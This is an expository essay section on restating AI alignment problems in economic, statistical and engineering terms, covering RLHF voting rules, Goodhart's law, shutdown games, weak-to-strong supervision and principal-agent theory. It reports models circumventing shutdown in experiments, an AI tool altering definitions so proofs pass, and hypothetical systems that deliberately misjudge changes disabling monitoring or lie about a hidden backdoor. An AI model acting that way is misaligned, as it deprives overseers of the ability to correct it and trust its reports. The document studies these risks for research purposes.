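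## Alignment questions stated as statistics, economics and engineering tasks

Alignment researchers have also written problems for people outside theoretical computer science. An economist can start from a simplified model of what people want, and an engineer can start from a test. These problems are often easier to state, but their usefulness depends more on whether the model or test is a good one.

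### Training on human feedback as an election

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model that scores each response, and trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person picks response *a* over response *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). Here *r* is the score, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The probability of picking *a* is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 99 per cent when *a* scores 5 points higher.

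This treats disagreement as noise around a single true score. But people also disagree because they want different things, and the developer may not know how training settles those disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training settles them by a voting rule called the Borda count. The learned scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative.

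*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that responses that win more often must have higher scores. If the model predicts too few wins for a response, raising its score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. The fitting therefore stops only when every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The result follows because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

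Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The Borda count scores each response by the average number of rivals it beats. A beats two rivals in the first group's ranking and none in the second's, so it scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C scores 0.4, so training that follows the Borda count favours B.

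B may well be the better choice because nobody ranks it last, but the result is easy to overturn. The table gives the scores after two small changes, with half a point for a tie.

| Response | Honest rankings | The 60 per cent put B last | Three paraphrases of A added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In the middle column, the larger group gets its favourite by pretending to dislike B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback have this incentive to misreport. In the last column, nobody's opinion has changed, but A now wins because the list contains more versions of it. This could easily happen by accident, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones, though somebody still has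 to decide which responses count as similar.

Even cleaning the data can change the voting rule. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority vote. Under that rule, A wins the original example.

The theorem is exact for an idealised model of training that has unlimited data, chooses pairs evenly, and can score each response independently. A real reward model computes every score from the same weights, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such a model can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, and the Borda count ranks B above C, but a real reward model might not.

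Siththaranjan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in practice, using a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the dangerous response 4 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on the pooled data preferred the dangerous response 25 per cent of the time. The voting analysis led to a change that an engineer could try, which was to estimate a range of scores for each response and judge it by the low end of that range. This reduced the 25 per cent figure to 13 per cent, with only a small loss in judging helpfulness.

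### How much satisfaction the votes can hide

A vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If including the information gives each user in the poorest fifth 10 points and takes 1 point from each of the others, it raises the average by 1.2 points but loses the vote 80 to 20.

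*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a training method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. Each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a user picks *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). A larger β makes choices follow utility more reliably.

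They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*⁻ᵝ)/(1 − *e*⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose one response is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the larger group and nothing to the smaller one. The special response has an average value of 0.2, against 0.08 for any other, so it is 2.5 times as good. With β at 5, the smaller group picks it 99 per cent of the time and the larger group 38 per cent of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. With slightly different numbers it wins exactly half. All the votes then look like coin tosses, and no amount of data reveals which response is special.

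Ordinary training on feedback does worse than this limit. In the worst case, distortion grows exponentially with β when developers also stop the model from drifting far from its original behaviour, as they usually do. The scores fit best on the pairs that people compare most often, so if most comparisons involve a response that the constraint on drift rules out, the scores can rank the remaining responses in the wrong order.

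Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores and instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method always achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit on drift. In the example of A, B and C, it would choose A. Whether users would be happier with A still depends on how strongly they feel, so a better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean a better result in every case.

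Other researchers have worked on the problem as Gölz and colleagues stated it. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reports that the Copeland rule is close to the best possible among rules that don't use chance. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once. Their method lets a system respond differently to different groups, and the data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are small, which suggests that real disagreements may be much milder than the worst case.

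Economists would also ask whether the developer is collecting the right information. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which a developer can learn how many people hold each set of preferences by collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one. If that holds up in practice, a developer can get better information by asking fewer people more questions each.

The economic restatement is useful, and it may even be a reduction under some conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of a known problem in voting theory when people's utilities are linear functions of a response's features. But "alignment" in this literature means choosing responses for people who disagree. Even with a perfect voting rule, we wouldn't know whether the trained system would follow the result in a situation that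 nobody voted on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) collects further social choice questions that newcomers can start from.

### Goodhart's law as selection on a noisy score

Even if everyone agreed, a reward model would make mistakes, and training favors responses with high scores whether or not those scores are accurate. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. To state this in statistical terms, let *V* be the true value of a response, *X* the error, and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. If we select responses with a very high *U*, what happens to *V*?

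Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true value of a response with score *u* is then

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

With equal variances, the expected true value is half the score, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2. A developer who trusts the score will expect too much, but selecting for higher scores still helps, since a score of 8 implies an expected true value of 4.

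The answer changes if extreme errors are more common. Suppose the true value *V* is still normal with variance 1, but the chance that the error exceeds a large number *t* is 1/*t*³. A response can score above 10 because it is exceptionally good, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²³, or because of a large error, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all scores above 10 therefore result from large errors. The expected true value is only about 0.3 for responses that score above 10, and about 0.03 for those that score above 100. Mild selection therefore gives some benefit, but the benefit nearly disappears as selection becomes extreme.

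Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the expected true value falls back to the average as the required score rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

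They also examined the usual safeguard, the same limit on drift that caused trouble in the voting problem. Developers measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over the new model's outputs, where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an output. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. For example, producing an output that scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts adds at least 10 to the average score. The original model in the example above produces such outputs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed, the divergence would be in the millions.

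Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. They used one to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for passages with extreme scores and found none high enough to make the trick worthwhile. These results are reassuring about those models, but the evidence about their errors is indirect, because a researcher can see *U* but not *V* and so can't measure *X* on its own.

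Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true performance eventually falls when a model trains too hard against a small reward model. If errors were both light-tailed and independent, harder training should keep improving the results. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In their example, the score is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet almost any response with an enormous score is a middling one with a large positive error, so its expected true value never rises much above 1, however high the score.

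This restatement is an idealised model, which is useful because it shows what the person posing the problem needs to find out. A statistician can work out what follows from a given kind of error, but whether real errors are of that kind depends on how reward models fail, which the restatement leaves out.

Later work has looked for safeguards that depend less on the answer. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued in 2025 for limiting drift as measured by the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare extreme behaviour much more heavily. In the example of the million-point output, this divergence is about 100 million, compared with 0.0003 under the earlier measure. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers and choose among them by score. It compares a rule that favours high scores exponentially with a more cautious one that favours them only in proportion,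 and looks for an intermediate rule.

### Will an agent let itself be switched off?

A person who notices that a system is pursuing the wrong goal could try to turn it off. The system may resist, even if nobody gave it the goal of staying on, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question of whether a robot will let a human switch it off as a game between the two. The robot can immediately take an action whose value to the human is *U*, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*.

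Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 60 per cent and −10 with probability 40 per cent. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits, a human who knows the action's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

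People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p*, so the robot should wait only if *p* is below 40 per cent. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*p*, so it should wait only if *p* is below 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, where people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

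As a robot becomes more confident, its reason to defer gets weaker, whether or not its confidence is justified. The model also assumes that the robot already aims to do what is best for the human, which is a large part of what alignment is supposed to achieve. The theorem shows that uncertainty can give such a robot a reason to accept correction, but not how to build such a robot.

Once the off-switch game had been defined, game theorists could vary its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it as a game of incomplete information, a standard type in economics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gave the human and the AI private information and found that telling either of them more can make the AI defer more often or less often. A designer who hoped to encourage deference by keeping the human better informed would need to check whether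 this works in the particular case.

### A puzzle for decision theorists

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley addressed a problem of this kind to decision theorists, in a paper whose subtitle calls it an engineering puzzle for them. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises it, Thornley wants an agent that meets three conditions:

- It shuts down when someone presses a button.
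- It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Unlike the off-switch game, this doesn't assume that the agent wants what people want. Thornley's main theorem shows why the conditions are hard to combine. It rests on six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

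Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses it, so the expected value is 7. By interfering, the agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent and raise the expected value to 9.4. Making the agent value both outcomes equally would remove the incentive to interfere, but the incentive would return if one outcome became even slightly better.

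Thornley proposes giving the agent gaps in its preferences. Someone torn between two careers may have no preference between them and still have none if one pays an extra £100 a year, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then choose the better-paid one. Thornley's agent would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would then lack a preference between shutting down now and shutting down later, so the theorem would not imply that it has a reason to interfere with the button. In a later paper, Thornley and four colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. Their results don't settle whether the same training would work on a large language model.

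Decision theory supplied both an obstacle and a candidate solution, and readers could see from the statement which assumptions they could try to drop. Thorstad objects to several parts of the statement, including the second condition, because we might want an agent that realises it is about to cause a disaster to ask someone to turn it off.

Another objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on what people ask. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Such preferences help with the first condition but may not be enough for the second, because a dog that has them could still learn to eat out of earshot.

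Thorstad also doubts that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe. An agent that cares about human welfare among other things might prefer shutdown to causing a disaster, so the argument needs further assumptions about what agents will want. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Two researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down, so confusion about the task may explain some of the resistance. Finally, Thorstad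 objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems perform worse, so developers need to know how serious the problem is before adopting them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two lines of work by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know, with an order to shut down added to each action. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is more practical and turns records of agents' past actions into tests of how they respond to shutdown.

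Economists have been invited to work on more of these questions. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes, for example, the question of how to get useful information from an AI adviser that may be trying to manipulate its user. Economists have studied manipulative advisers for decades, but they normally treat the adviser's goals as fixed. A developer can change an AI's goals by retraining it, and an AI that knows this may choose its answers to avoid being changed. Standard results about contracts also have to be applied with care, because some assume that the hired agent can't severely harm its employer.

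### From a worry to a measurement

Engineers need a task, some data and a metric for comparing attempts before they start, but they rarely need a theorem. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed a list of experiments, most of which still had to be built.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built eight small grid games, several of them based on problems from that list. Each game has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designer wanted. An agent that earns full reward by doing something destructive gets a poor performance score. Two standard learning methods did badly on many of the games. The games made several worries measurable, but only in worlds so small that the designers could write down exactly what they wanted.

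In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do the same for scalable oversight, using real language models, in their work on weak-to-strong generalisation. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they proposed a substitute in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model stands in for the more capable system. The experiment has three steps.

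1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Train the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught with correct answers − small model).

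If the three steps give accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or one half. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's errors did not lower the large model's accuracy.

Burns and colleagues used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4. On ordinary language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about half, and it rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers. The PGR was only about 10 per cent for predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. Of the three kinds of task they tried, which also included chess puzzles, predicting preferences is the closest to what alignment needs, so the best results came from tasks that matter less for alignment.

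The set-up has also attracted some other researchers. OpenAI released code and announced $10 million in grants for this and related topics. Within a year Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur, who work on the theory of algorithms, had proved a theorem about when the student beats the teacher. They measure error by squared distance, and assume that the student picks the best fit to the teacher's answers from a convex set of functions that includes the true one. The student's error is then lower than the teacher's by at least the average squared disagreement between them. AI agents have since worked on the task too.

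The theorem clarifies one of the weaknesses that Burns and colleagues named. A much more capable system may be very good at predicting what its human supervisors will say, including their errors. It would then disagree with them very little, and the theorem would guarantee almost no gain. GPT-2's mistakes may have been harder for GPT-4 to imitate than ours will be for a future system. Burns and colleagues also worried that GPT-4 had learned these tasks from human text during pre-training, whereas a future system may need abilities that no human text demonstrates.

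The experiment is thus an idealised model of human supervision, and PGR is a proxy for how well that supervision succeeds. Calculating PGR requires the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, which researchers have only because they chose tasks they could already grade. Nobody can calculate PGR for the tasks that motivated the work. A method that raises PGR is still worth knowing about, but its developer will need some other reason to believe that it works on those tasks.

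### Alignment as generalisation

Passing one test may be weak evidence that a system will pass the next. Learning theory is the study of when success on a sample extends to cases outside it. In October 2026, the computer scientists Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used it to restate alignment as a whole in *Alignment via Generalization*. They propose replacing a single training score with a large collection of specific requirements, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements it trained on will also meet others it has never encountered.

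A developer might train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. One version may imitate them better on average because it predicts small movements on wide roads more accurately, but be much worse at avoiding a rare hazard, which hardly affects the average. To prevent this, the developer can state each requirement as a triple (ℓ, *D*, τ): a way to measure loss, a set of situations, and the largest acceptable average loss. Avoiding collisions in hazardous situations is one requirement, and stopping fully at stop signs is another. Once the car meets a requirement, it gets no extra credit for doing even better on it, so smooth driving on wide roads can't make up for collisions.

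The aim is to minimise the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the population of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to check this. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and a developer wants to catch any system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5 per cent of requirements. It is enough to draw 120 new requirements, test the system on 35 new examples for each, and reject it if it fails any requirement. A system that bad has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it applies equally to a simple program and a huge neural network.

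They also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on requirements the system is failing. It provably satisfies all the training requirements if a single model could satisfy them with room to spare and the developer can reliably train a good model for any weighting. The first condition may fail when people disagree. If 60 per cent of users require answer A and 40 per cent require answer B, there may be no such model, and the developer must again choose a voting rule.

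One open question that learning theorists can work on is how many requirements a system must be trained to meet before it will also meet most of the others. This is likely to be difficult, since existing theory often can't explain why neural networks generalise even on ordinary tasks.

The second question is where the population of requirements should come from. If the population faithfully represents what people intend, the restatement comes close to a reduction, because a system that meets nearly all the requirements does nearly everything people wanted. If it omits something important, so will the 120 tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, though they note that it might share blind spots with the system under test. A car maker can start with traffic law and accident records. It is harder to say where the developer of a general-purpose assistant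 should start, and learning theorists have no special knowledge of that.

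## What is lost when an alignment question is restated

A learning theorist who works out how many requirements a developer must test has answered the question as posed, even if the requirements are the wrong ones. Premise 3 is that a restatement matches the original problem closely enough that solving the restatement helps with the original.

One way to judge fidelity is to imagine that somebody has solved the restatement, and then list what else would have to be true. UK AISI does this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its sketch for a system trained by debate has four claims:

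- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the system plays well enough.
- The system will behave in much the same way after deployment.
- For safety, it is enough that the system is correct most of the time.

A theorem about debate supports the claim that the game rewards correct answers. Even with the best possible version of that theorem, the developer would still have to defend the other three claims. The fidelity of the restatement therefore depends on more than the formula sent to the solver. The theorem becomes more useful if other people establish the rest of the argument, but it is useless if one of the other claims is false.

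Restatements of alignment questions tend to lose fidelity in five ways, and each needs a different repair.

### Errors that a system can choose

Learning theory usually guarantees that a system will be right in all but a small fraction ε of cases. UK AISI points out that the standard theory treats the remaining errors as randomly scattered among those cases. In the worst case for safety, however, a capable system controls which cases it gets wrong.

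Suppose an AI system reviews a million changes to a company's software, and ten of those changes would switch off the company's monitoring of AI. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee permits 1,000 mistaken reviews. If the mistakes are random, the chance that the system misjudges at least one of the ten dangerous changes is about 1 per cent. But a system that can recognise the ten could approve all of them and still satisfy the guarantee, because they would account for only ten of the 1,000 permitted mistakes.

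This assumption can slip in without anyone making a mistake. It is normal in the field, so a learning theorist may see no reason to mention it, and a seeker from outside the field may not know to ask about it. To prevent this, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* builds the difficulty into the problems themselves. One problem is how to limit what a system can do when it fails. Another is to bound the largest harm that an adversary of a given strength could cause.

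A seeker could instead demand a guarantee for every possible input, but that may make the problem too hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results of this kind. Deciding whether an ordinary feed-forward network has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, so no practical method is likely to work for every network. For programs of unrestricted power, no such method can exist. These results concern the hardest cases, and a developer might be able to build a network that is easier to check. Still, the seeker may have to choose between leaving out the adversary and keeping the question faithful but unanswerable.

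### A target next to the one that was wanted

The debate theorems use correct answers as a proxy for honesty. UK AISI wants honesty partly because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions about the security of a program. One answers honestly, getting 90 right and guessing wrong on the other ten. The other can answer all 100 correctly but lies about the five that would reveal a hidden way into the program. The second system gets 95 right, so it scores higher than the first despite lying.

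Replacing honesty with correctness as the target can also make the theorist's work harder than necessary, because correctness is a stricter requirement. UK AISI hopes that a good definition of honesty would let theorists weaken the assumptions about stability and computing power that its debate protocol now needs. An outsider could spend a year trying to remove an assumption that a better target would have made unnecessary.

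The Netflix Prize shows that solvers can meet a substitute target without producing a solution that gets fully used. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos succeeded with a blend of hundreds of models. Netflix paid the prize but never used the complete winning entry.

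Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on the company's recommendations, explained why on its technology blog in 2012. The extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work needed to run the new methods. The business had also changed. Many customers now streamed films, so Netflix could see what they played and whether they finished it. Predicted ratings had become only one part of a good recommendation.

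But Netflix had already benefited from the contest. After the first year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43 per cent with a combination of 107 methods. Netflix took the two best, adapted them from the contest's 100 million ratings to the more than 5 billion it held, and was still using both in 2012. It could do this because the team had handed over its code to collect a smaller annual prize. The contest's score counted all gains in accuracy equally, but only the early ones were valuable to Netflix. A seeker who uses a substitute target should therefore ask for the solvers' methods as well as their scores.

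### The judges left out of the game

In the simplest theory of debate, the judge always answers easy questions correctly. Real judges share biases and blind spots.

If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of assessing a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding more judges will lower that figure further. A debater who knows about the misconception can gain by steering the debate towards it.

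Experiments at OpenAI showed that debaters could also win over human judges by using ambiguous language. For instance, a debater might use a word in one sense to make a claim and in another to defend it. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to prevent this. If the debater is an AI, the opponent can question a copy saved earlier in the debate, before it was clear which meaning would be convenient. No one can save a copy of a human debater. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* notes that more recent experiments with human debaters have not used cross-examination, and asks researchers to find out whether its benefit can be reproduced with people.

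*Cognitive Science* is also a good model of how to write a problem statement, because it lists its assumptions. One is that somebody could in principle establish how good each of the AI's answers is. Another is that the AI being trained has more expertise in the task than both the people judging it and any other AI systems that may help them. A psychologist can see from the first of these that the problem excludes disputes about values, where people may not agree on how good an answer is.

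However, putting the judge back into the theory means having to model the judge's mistakes. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda asked which human errors would *not* count as systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. A complete account of how people misjudge AI systems would be nearly as hard to produce as a solution to the alignment problem. UK AISI compromises by assuming that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, without trying to explain why.

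### A theorem about a different learner

The agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin showed that many different networks can fit the same training data. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains which of these networks training will produce when the learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights, instead of settling on one, and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well.

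After a large number *n* of examples, the learner favours the region of settings with the smallest value of approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*.

Here *L* is the average loss per example in that region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how finely the weights must be tuned to achieve that loss. Suppose the rule the designers intended has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5. A more complicated rule also exploits the raters' mistakes, which gives it a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,146 for the intended rule and 1,461 for the more complicated one, so the learner favours the intended rule. After 100,000 examples, the totals are about 11,058 and 10,576, so the learner favours the more complicated rule. The switch happens at around 49,000 examples.

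An alignment researcher would like to have such a forecast for a real system. But developers train real systems with gradient descent, which starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the loss. Gradient descent might stay with the intended rule long after 49,000 examples because no small step leads to the complicated rule, or it might reach the complicated rule much sooner because it happened to start nearby. The formula leaves out the step size and the starting weights, which can both affect the result.

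UK AISI acknowledges a significant gap between real training and theoretical models of it. It asks for a systematic list of the practices that theory doesn't explain, such as particular batch sizes and ways of adjusting the step size, so that researchers can find out which they can safely ignore. Reinforcement learning widens the gap because the system's behaviour affects the data it learns from.

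Researchers can still use the theory to choose what to measure. They can estimate a local version of λ in a network trained by gradient descent, and UK AISI asks whether changes in it predict changes in the network's abilities or honesty. Researchers can test this experimentally without assuming that the network is a Bayesian learner.

### Definitions that did the hard part

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of a programmer who wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible. The example sets aside the difficulty of describing human values, since the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But people may not know the true basic structure of the universe. If the AI adopts a better theory of physics that doesn't mention atoms, something has to determine which patterns in the new theory count as carbon.

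A mathematician who receives the goal as a function to maximise will never encounter this difficulty, because the function is already defined for every state of the model. The problem statement therefore assumes an answer to the question the example was meant to raise.

The word "safe" presents the same kind of difficulty. A mathematician who applied to the funding website Manifund proposed to translate existing AI safety research into Lean, the proof-checking language. The applicant admitted that the theoretical part of AI safety needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs, and that it has no good mathematical definition of a safe system. Translating a definition into Lean can make it unambiguous, but it may still be the wrong definition.

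A good definition can also be lost after the seeker has written it. The applicant had seen Claude Code, an AI programming tool, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean would accept the proof because it checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file.

Großmann raises a broader objection about the definition of alignment. If nobody states in advance what a system is intended to do, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. But setting a target in advance means choosing among the values of people who disagree, and those values may change, partly because people use AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single definition of alignment with human values. It matters less for a narrow question, such as whether a system disabled its monitoring after being told to leave it alone.

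### What economists know about untrustworthy agents

Economists have studied delegation for decades. In their principal–agent models, a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. This resembles alignment so closely that several researchers have proposed using the theory directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared designing an AI's objectives to writing a contract that can't cover every eventuality. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined some of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals.

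A central idea in these models is the agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to pay for its work. Suppose a worker succeeds 80 per cent of the time with effort and 40 per cent without, and the effort costs the worker the equivalent of £10. The employer sees only whether the work succeeded and can't fine the worker for failing. Effort adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least £25 to make the effort worthwhile. With a £25 bonus, the worker expects to receive £20 for £10 worth of effort, so the rent is £10.

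In 2019 Christiano described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people can no longer recover control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that the literature is reassuring only if institutions or rivals can restrain the agents.

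Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted economists and Christiano about the dispute for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano told them that the scenario requires only ordinary rents, and that the main harm comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated to gain power. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the agency rent doesn't include the harm to the employer. The theory can help to estimate how much wealth AI agents might acquire, but not to predict what they will do with it.

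The literature is even less informative about unforeseen disasters. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In most economic models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, so these models can't provide evidence that such surprises are unlikely.

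Economists could drop that assumption, and a few have. In one model, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that harm future ones, and is worse off as a result. Carlier and Davidson thought that we learn little from models like this because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions also follow quite directly. He is probably right that simple models can be useful, but a developer can't use a model like this to find out whether there is an action they have overlooked.

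Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. As a reader complained, they didn't explain how they searched, and the count is from 2020, so it is weak evidence about the field today. They thought an economist could still usefully study how rents depend on competition and the difficulty of monitoring. For instance, AI systems are easy to copy, which might increase competition among them and lower their rents.

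LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one should always ask who a system's principal is, meaning for whom it is aligned, and that better objectives or better monitoring won't settle this. For example, a police force may buy a system meant to predict crime, but trained on arrest records. These partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so the system keeps sending them back to the same districts. Residents there are among those most affected, but have the least power to correct the system. A restatement with one principal leaves out the conflict between the residents and the police.

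LaCroix also notes that employees arrive with their own interests, whereas developers write an AI's objective. Developers do write the score used in training, but the system can still learn a goal that nobody wrote, like the agent that ran to the right. In that respect, a developer may be in much the same position as an employer.

### The case against handing over the important parts

Some critics think the most important parts of alignment can't be restated for outsiders at all. The version of their argument below combines points from several writings.

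1. The questions that matter most don't yet have precise statements.
2. Stating them requires an understanding that a seeker can't easily pass on.
3. Talented people who lack this understanding will do work that doesn't help, and neither they nor their funders will notice.
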